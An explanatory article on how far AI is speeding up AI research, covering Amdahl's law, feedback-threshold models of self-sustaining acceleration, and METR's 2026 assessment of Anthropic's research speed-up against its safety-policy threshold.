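Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The table shows how the overall speed-up changes as AI does more of those 100 hours of work.

| Share done by AI | Hours needed if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI's share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
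| None | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 55 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 19 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.9 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | no limit |

A gradualist can point out that research speeds up as soon as AI takes over the first task. When AI does 50 per cent of the tasks, people are still indispensable, but research already goes nearly twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes more than five times as fast, although under a strict definition recursive self-improvement would not yet have begun.

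The same table can also support the view that change will be sharp. Going from no automation to 90 per cent raises the speed from 1 to 5.3, while automating the last 10 per cent raises it from 5.3 to 10, a bigger gain from automating a ninth as much work. The contrast is more extreme if the AI is almost infinitely fast. A laboratory that automates 99 per cent of its research can then go at most 100 times as fast, because people still have to do the last 1 per cent. That limit disappears once the last 1 per cent is automated too. The curve has no jumps, but it becomes very steep near full automation. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest.

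Automating the last tenth of research matters less for predicting when a particular result will arrive. Suppose a research programme would take people ten years. If AI does half the work throughout, at ten times the speed, the programme takes five and a half years. At 90 per cent it takes just under two years, and at 100 per cent it takes one. The first half of the automation saves four and a half years, while the last tenth saves less than one. Someone forecasting the date of transformative AI should therefore care a great deal about early, partial automation, although the final step matters more for the pace of research afterwards.

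### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks done one after another, but real researchers change their plans when one kind of work gets faster. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster, while computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's researchers by a factor of 5 at most. By the formula, a speed-up of 50 means that thinking takes up about 98 per cent of research time, and a speed-up of 5 means that computing takes up 80 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, but the guesses can still be consistent because Yudkowsky assumed that the faster thinkers would switch to smaller experiments that needed less computing power. When people can rearrange the work like this, the formula underestimates the gain.

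The calculation can also overestimate the speed-up. If people in the first example have to spend ten extra hours checking the AI's work, the research takes 65 hours instead of 55, and the speed-up falls from 1.8 to about 1.5. Work that is easy for AI may also be work that nobody needed much more of. And if experiments have to wait for chips, the waiting is part of the share that doesn't get faster, so a laboratory could automate every task its employees do and still be limited to a small speed-up.

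More research also doesn't always bring proportionally more progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a dispute over whether better algorithms will become so hard to find, or so dependent on computing power, that the feedback loop stalls. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, doubling the speed of research keeps progress steady for only one more step. The table's figures for the research speed-up hold only if a given amount of research keeps producing the same amount of progress.

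Finally, the formula describes a single moment. It takes f and s as given, but if AI improves AI, today's research will raise both. A speed-up of 1.8 could make the next model arrive sooner, and that model might do 60 per cent of the work, or 51 per cent. The formula doesn't predict which, so it can't show whether progress will keep accelerating.

### A safety case that waits for full automation

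AI companies have to decide how much acceleration to worry about before these questions are settled. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and criticized it for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it. METR's reviewers wrote that such acceleration could also contribute to the danger.

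In the table, a laboratory at 90 per cent automation could truthfully report that its AI can't do research without people, even though the laboratory was doing research more than five times as fast as before. It would also have about a fifth of the expected time to test each new generation of models and prepare safeguards.

METR's reviewers also criticized a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model, which Anthropic had relied on in part. They thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

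The review ultimately agreed that the risk was very low. METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development on its own in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. The review criticised an argument that focused mainly on the danger of full automation, but it isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 had accelerated research to a dangerous degree.

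In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI takeoff, suggests three ways to look for early warning signs. Companies can track whether software progress is speeding up, test whether AI systems can complete hard AI research tasks alone, and use randomised trials as well as surveys to measure how much more productive employees become when they use AI. He wants companies to have outside oversight and stronger information security in place by the time these signs appear, because faster progress could make misuse and loss of control more likely even if people were still doing some of the research.

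## Can gradual progress cross a sharp threshold?

In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, whether partly automated research will keep accelerating depends on one number, the feedback strength. Progress behaves very differently when this number is above 1 than when it is below 1. Small improvements can move AI research across that threshold, and a laboratory might cross it without noticing.

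### Adding up the feedback

The model builds on a general model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, researchers improve a technology, and the level it has already reached affects how much they can add. Here the technology is algorithmic efficiency, which can be measured by how long it takes to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

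Past discoveries can make the next one easier, by giving researchers better methods, or harder, by using up the obvious ideas. Economists express the net effect as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent rise in another. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the amount researchers add to it each month by 0.4 per cent, the direct elasticity is 0.4. Researchers are adding more, but the total has grown faster than the additions, so the percentage growth rate falls. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct elasticity is well below one, and steady progress has required more and more research effort.

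AI adds a second route. Higher efficiency produces a more capable model from the same training compute, and the more capable model contributes more to research. The effects of the two steps multiply. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the monthly additions by 0.25 per cent, this route contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The feedback strength, E, is the sum of the two routes:

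E = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on improvement)

In this example E is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Capability has no natural unit, but this doesn't affect the result, because a scale that doubled the first number in the brackets would halve the second.

Other feedback loops can be added in the same way. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues include algorithms that reduce the compute needed to run models, so the same chips can support more AI researchers. That loop could push the system over the threshold even if the main one was not enough on its own.

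### On either side of one

If E is above one, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and the acceleration is self-sustaining. If E is below one, the growth rate falls.

When E is constant and outside inputs are fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the last, because it requires twice the absolute gain while progress is 2^E times as fast. The table applies this to a laboratory whose first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make its methods about a thousand times as efficient.

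| Feedback strength | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

In the last row, doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite series of doublings, including the first, would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first alone. For this laboratory, that is about 46 months, so the model, taken literally, gives infinite efficiency in under four years.

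The same arithmetic gives E from the doubling times of the hypothetical company Alder. After Alder automated all its research, its doublings took six, eight and eleven months, so E was a little under 0.6. When it kept 200 people, its doublings took six, five and four months, so E was about 1.3.

When E is close to 1, it is hard to tell which side of the threshold a laboratory is on. The first ten doublings take 62 months at an E of 0.99 and 58 months at 1.01. If E stayed constant, each doubling at the first laboratory would take longer than the last, while the second laboratory would reach infinity in about 72 years. No real measurement of algorithmic progress is precise enough to distinguish the two within the first ten doublings, and E is bound to change within 72 years.

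AI companies have been increasing their staff and chips roughly threefold a year, which can keep progress steady, or even speed it up, when E is well below one. A chart of rising AI capability therefore can't show which side of the threshold a company is on. Finding out requires an estimate of how capability would change without the extra staff and chips.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues attempt such an estimate by rearranging the condition into parts that people might measure. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity called research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than one:

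1. The return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1.
2. The response of the index to efficiency. Across past models the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that efficiency has the same effect as compute.
3. The proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. This is the one they can't fill in.

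The third number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, and those seven points must help research roughly as much as tripling research effort would. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On these assumptions, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

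A rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the rise would have been more than ninefold.

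The three numbers then multiply to about 0.6. That is below one, but it isn't an estimate of E, because the rearrangement moved the direct effect into the return to research. E would be 0.6 if the direct effect were zero and 0.8 if it were 0.5. The doubling times can't be calculated from the calibration alone.

Several assumptions could change the verdict:

- The return to research may not be 1. The assumed tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate of progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A later estimate that covers every stage puts progress at tenfold a year. If effort still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which is less than the 9 per cent estimate.
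- Research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research spending this accounts for, so the calibration ignores it. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return and a higher threshold.
- The ratio of growth rates measures the return to research only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. It would become unreliable just as an acceleration began.
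- Algorithmic gains may not be interchangeable with compute. There is evidence that many of them work much better in large training runs than in small ones, in which case a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would get less from them.
- The calibration leaves out the loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips.

The 9 per cent figure is uncertain for other reasons. Staff may well overestimate how much Claude helps them, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and the survey appeared in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is for Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure also measures uplift, which tends to be larger than the gain in research as a whole. All this suggests the true average was lower. But the value of each point may have risen over time. If it had climbed steadily from 3 per cent in early 2025 to 15 per cent, the average would still be 9 per cent, and the newest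 model would be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

In their note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right, because the calibration is weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun and almost no evidence about how soon it might. Its main use is to show that measuring how much more research a company gets done with each new model would settle the matter.

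### Growth spurts

So far E has been constant, but AI is likely to help with some parts of training much more than others, which can raise E above one for a while and then lower it again.

Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. When AI makes the second process twice as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 75. The next doubling brings it to 62.5, and the one after to 56.25. Even if the second process improves faster and faster, the total can never fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of working hours.

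At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by about half a per cent. After three doublings, the same improvement raises it by about a ninth of a per cent. This effect is part of the feedback loop, so E falls as it weakens. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which acceleration sustains itself for a time and then stalls, unless AI also starts to improve the process that is limiting overall efficiency.

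A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much further.

The size of a spurt depends on how much of the total resource use AI can reduce. If the second process had used 99 of the 100 units, overall efficiency could have risen nearly 100-fold before it stalled, which would feel like an explosion to people at the time. AI will probably first improve the parts where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing a new network design takes far more, because it requires more training. Some early acceleration could therefore come from improvements that soon run out, so a laboratory that measured an E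 of 1.1 in one year would still have to find out where the gains were coming from.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at much the same threshold by another route. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for the average number of people that each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if it is above one. Burtsev asks the equivalent question about a small improvement in AI's ability to do research. Does it lead to a bigger improvement in the next generation of models, or a smaller one? His reproduction number is

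R = (potential gain × share that survives) / hardening

The potential gain is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity. Only part of that gain is realized, because people have to check the AI's work, find chips to test it on and build it into the next model. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. An improvement grows from one generation to the next if R is above one and shrinks if R is below one, much like the number of neutrons in Fermi's pile.

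Burtsev measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. If that cost falls in step with algorithmic efficiency, and if the delay between generations is ignored, R is above one exactly when E is. In his version, R does not depend on the number of researchers or chips. Doubling them speeds up the feedback and the hardening equally, so a rich laboratory can make very rapid progress without coming any closer to the threshold. R is also not defined by a level of intelligence or the absence of people. A laboratory with many efficient human reviewers can have a higher surviving share than a fully autonomous system whose ideas mostly fail their tests.

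Above the threshold, the delay between an improvement and its effect on research limits the speed of the process. Suppose R is 1.5 and a gain takes six months to improve research. A small lead then needs at least about ten months to double, however many people and chips the laboratory adds. Only shorter development cycles or a higher R would shorten that time.

Burtsev simulates AI progress under different potential gains, keeping everything else the same. In the simulations, progress gets harder as capability approaches a ceiling, and a larger share of the gain survives as AI improves. He places "AGI", meaning broad competence at economically or scientifically relevant tasks, halfway to the ceiling and "ASI", a much higher standard, 80 per cent of the way there. His formula gives the highest value of R in each case.

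| Potential gain | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

He chose 24 years so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts. Nobody has measured the potential gain, so the dates aren't forecasts, and the pattern is more informative. In the second row R never comes close to one, yet feedback still brings AGI forward by more than two years and ASI by more than twenty. In the third row R is above one only between about 11 and 30 per cent of the way to the ceiling, and falls back below one well before AGI arrives. Nothing dramatic happens when R crosses one in either direction, but AGI comes 11 years earlier than without feedback. A new scientific idea could raise the ceiling and start another period with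 R above one.

A group of laboratories can also cross the threshold together. If each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 of an improvement in that company's next generation, and to another 0.4 at the other company through published papers or staff who change jobs, then every improvement produces 1.1 in total. That is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither company could sustain alone. Burtsev proves the general result for any number of research groups. An audit of one company's feedback could therefore place it below the threshold even when the industry as a whole is above it.

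### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter generations

At an E of 1.2, the simple model reached infinite efficiency in 46 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. He also shows that the infinity depends on treating progress as continuous. In practice, a company must design a model, train it and put it to work before that model can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

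If every generation takes at least a week, only a finite number can fit into any given period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end, however large the gains were. Infinite growth in finite time requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and it requires the gains to add up to more than any limit. Ord proves that these two conditions together are enough.

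Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen within four years. But if successive generations took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit. Capability would then be finite at every date, even if each generation multiplied it by an astronomical number.

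Doubling time can keep shrinking even if generation time stays fixed. Suppose that each generation takes exactly a year and squares the efficiency of the last, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The first year contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, so the average doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half. Efficiency grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at the end of every year. Ord thinks that if growth becomes faster than exponential, it is more likely to be of this kind, because generation times surely have a lower limit. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

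If generation times eventually stop shrinking, and each generation still improves capability by the same percentage, he expects growth in an explosion to start at the pace of human research and speed up as AI shortens each generation. Growth would then settle at a much faster but constant rate, and level off as capability approaches some limit.

The proof limits what we can conclude from measuring E. Even in a continuous model, E can be above one at every moment without producing infinite growth, if it falls towards one quickly enough. A measured E above one is evidence that an explosion has begun, but Ord points out that the outcome depends on the whole future course of the feedback, which we can't determine from measurements over a limited period. He suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times.

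Much of this matters little for transformative AI, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. Ord himself stresses that research running ten times as fast as people could manage alone would fit a decade of progress into every year, without changing the shape of the curve. That could be transformative and dangerous even if E never reached one.

### Where full automation fits

Whether a laboratory still needs people doesn't determine the value of E. Ord sets out the version of Jones's model that several recent studies of automated research use, and this model shows why. One parameter, λ, measures how well research divides among more workers. At a λ of 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work. The other, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At a β of 0.3, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth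 rate by about a fifth if the workforce stays the same.

With only human researchers, E is 1 − β, which is always below one. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI workers that the same chips can run, so E rises to 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, E is 1.3 and the acceleration sustains itself. But if ideas get harder to find more quickly, with a β of 0.8, E is only 0.8 and progress still slows down, so full automation is not sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

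It isn't necessary either. Suppose AI supplies only part of the research effort, so that 1 per cent more AI labour adds s per cent to the total. Then E is 1 + sλ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, E exceeds one once s exceeds one half, when people still do much of the work. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports a much lower threshold from a related model, in which automating 13 per cent of tasks is enough for fully explosive growth.

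Such low thresholds depend on an assumption in both calculations that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour, so the tasks that only people can do never hold up the rest. If those tasks do hold up the rest, adding more AI workers helps less and less, s falls, and E may drop back below one. The model's creators consider such bottlenecks important, but they also find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. In the extreme case, where research can't go faster than its slowest human step, E stays low until AI takes over that step, and full automation and self-sustaining acceleration could arrive almost together. People who expect a sudden change when the last human researcher leaves are implicitly assuming something close to this.

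The threshold is therefore at an E of one, and it is sharp only in its long-run implications, assuming outside inputs and E stay constant. It separates research that speeds itself up from research that needs more and more people and chips to avoid slowing down. Crossing it doesn't mean a new kind of machine has arrived, because the same model can be above the threshold in a company that puts its ideas to use quickly and below it in one where a shortage of chips delays them.

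## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

To tell whether AI research is close to sustaining its own acceleration, someone has to measure how much a company's own models speed up its progress. Until late 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on the companies' own claims. The best measurement so far comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its results on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the change.

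### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let its staff use Anthropic's models for free. They held about 15 interviews and received test scores for unreleased models. They also saw records of training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The project was separate from the employee-like access for METR staff that Anthropic announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

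METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic said it was cutting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Readers can examine at least an outline of the case that progress sped up, but very little of the case that AI was the cause.

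### A steeper line

The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a passage that Chan and Huamani quote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

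Unreleased models affect this result. Anthropic finished training three of them, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz thinks these internal models rule out the view that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, which someone looking only at released models could argue. Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on testing and safety that Anthropic publishes with each new model) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

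The estimate depends on method more than the confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the index may not measure them fairly.

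METR's wider judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They added that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. News reports have described these two numbers differently. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the speed-up could be anywhere between them, and Mowshowitz calls them a confidence interval, but METR gave them as examples of values it would find unsurprising. The only statistical interval, 1.5 to 2.8, applies to AECI alone.

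The result surprised METR. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best-known forecasters of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR explains that progress depends heavily on growing compute and that research has diminishing returns, so a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute was not growing faster than before.

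If growing compute contributes no more to Anthropic's progress than it used to, the contribution from better methods must have grown by a larger factor than total progress did. Suppose that each used to supply half of the progress. If the total rises from 1 to 1.9 and compute still supplies 0.5, better methods must now supply 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before. Nobody outside the company knows the real split, but the same conclusion holds for any split.

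### Could the tests exaggerate the change?

AECI consists of tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to messier work, where success is harder to define. It found a large gap of this kind in March 2026, according to its *Notes*. Software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code by AI agents that its researchers examined, even though the code had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. A company that trains its models on tasks with checkable answers could raise its scores twice as fast without making the models twice as useful. METR notes, however, that AECI has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects, so the error could go either way.

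The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR says Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison. A new training method can also speed up progress for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, as happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Scores for reasoning models jumped and then rose two to three times as fast. Reasoning models were on sale well before October 2025, so they don't directly explain the later change at Anthropic.

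The obvious independent test is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. In early 2026 it showed little change from the existing trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at a 50 per cent success rate, and on it or just below at 80 per cent. He expected Mythos to be well ahead of the trend, with a horizon of about 40 hours at 50 per cent and 6 hours at 80 per cent. The 6-hour figure would represent six months of progress in two months. But he calculated both figures from Anthropic's index, so they can't confirm the index's results. The longest task in METR's collection took 30 hours, so the collection couldn't test the 40-hour prediction.

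Counting discoveries is a way to measure AI's effect on research without benchmarks. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithm design to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such records are closer than test scores to what people want from research. But discoveries appear in them only after a delay, and they omit whatever companies keep private, which at AI laboratories includes most of the methods relevant here.

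### How much of the gain comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but says this is substantially uncertain. It bases the estimate partly on ruling out other explanations, such as faster growth in compute. A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez none of them explains why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so the 80 per cent applies to October 2026, not the whole year.

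Reasoning by elimination is only as good as the list of possible causes, and Anthropic removed most of the positive evidence. The guess is still worth working through, because it is easy to mistake a doubled pace for a doubling caused by AI. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of that 0.9 gain, it contributes 0.72, and the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one. The research speed-up from AI is then 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6.

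| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Share of the gain due to AI | Pace without AI | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 100% | 1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The table assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace, which isn't quite right, since Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude Code during 2025. If AI had made the old pace 1.1 times as fast as unaided research, the speed-up in the third row would rise from 1.6 to nearly 1.8. Even so, on METR's central figures, AI alone has not yet doubled the speed of research. Its effect is probably substantial, though, whereas a year earlier it was hard to detect.

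### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees give much higher numbers. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully hand over up to 20 per cent of their work to Claude, mostly the tedious parts (Shibu 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). By April 2026 staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model in October made them around 12 times as productive, about twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. The Indian Express describes 12 as an average, while Infobae describes it as an upper figure.

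METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the company's. In May, it had already been sceptical of a staff survey when reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its own survey of AI users that month asked separately about speed (how much less time a task takes) and value (how much more useful work gets done) (METR, 2026). An engineer who builds ten charts in the time it used to take to build one is ten times as fast at making charts, but if only two of them are worth having, the gain in value is much smaller.

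Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa asked what this implied for individual researchers. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, but if the new code were as good as the old, standard economic models would put the gain from coding agents alone above a factor of two. One version, which assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, puts the gain between 2.33 and 2.66.

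Kwa also listed reasons the estimate could be too high. AI might write more than twice as many lines for the same function. People might also be producing a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves, worth perhaps 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code, or producing code because it's fun. Anthropic could settle much of this with internal data.

AI can make individual researchers much faster while speeding up their company's research only modestly. In the system card for Mythos, Anthropic put its overall gain in research and development "well short of" a factor of two. Kwa saw no contradiction with a higher figure for individual researchers, since research needs compute as well as labour. Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose staff time used to take up 41 per cent of a research project's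 duration, and waiting for experiments the other 59 per cent. If AI makes staff 12 times as fast and experiments take as long as before, research goes 1.6 times as fast, the same as METR's central figures imply.

On those assumptions, the recent jump in the polls hardly matters. When staff went from 6 times as productive to 12, research would have gone only from about 1.5 to 1.6 times its normal speed. The example is crude, since researchers can change which experiments they run, and the polls may be far too high. But it suggests that future surveys reporting twentyfold or fiftyfold productivity gains wouldn't be evidence of much further acceleration, unless AI also reduced the number or cost of experiments needed.

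### Does AI do the research or help with it?

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a public reply to METR's assessment that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his reply.

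In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" covers work that Claude does under human supervision. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for caution. Even taken at face value, the share is too small to explain METR's result. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.6 times, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still led.

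OpenAI made a comparable claim on 6 September, saying that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hasn't opened its records to an assessment like METR's. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that human staff had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a system that can make progress in deep learning research by March 2028. The current system would be valuable even with frequent supervision, but nobody can tell from its abilities how much it speeds up research without knowing how much such tasks were holding research back.

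Outside tests of autonomous research have produced less favourable results. In the NeurIPS experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 coped with the engineering but not with failing approaches, and the original researchers rejected the results of both projects. A further run of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same. Anthropic has since trained better models, but the pattern agrees with what METR heard in its interviews. An agent that can carry out a plan but can't recognise a bad one is useful to a researcher who can, and would be much less useful to a laboratory with no researchers.

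### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

In its safety policy, Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring AI use throughout its own development. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than a factor of two.

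The unpublished version of that report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe and said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, concluded from the main assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

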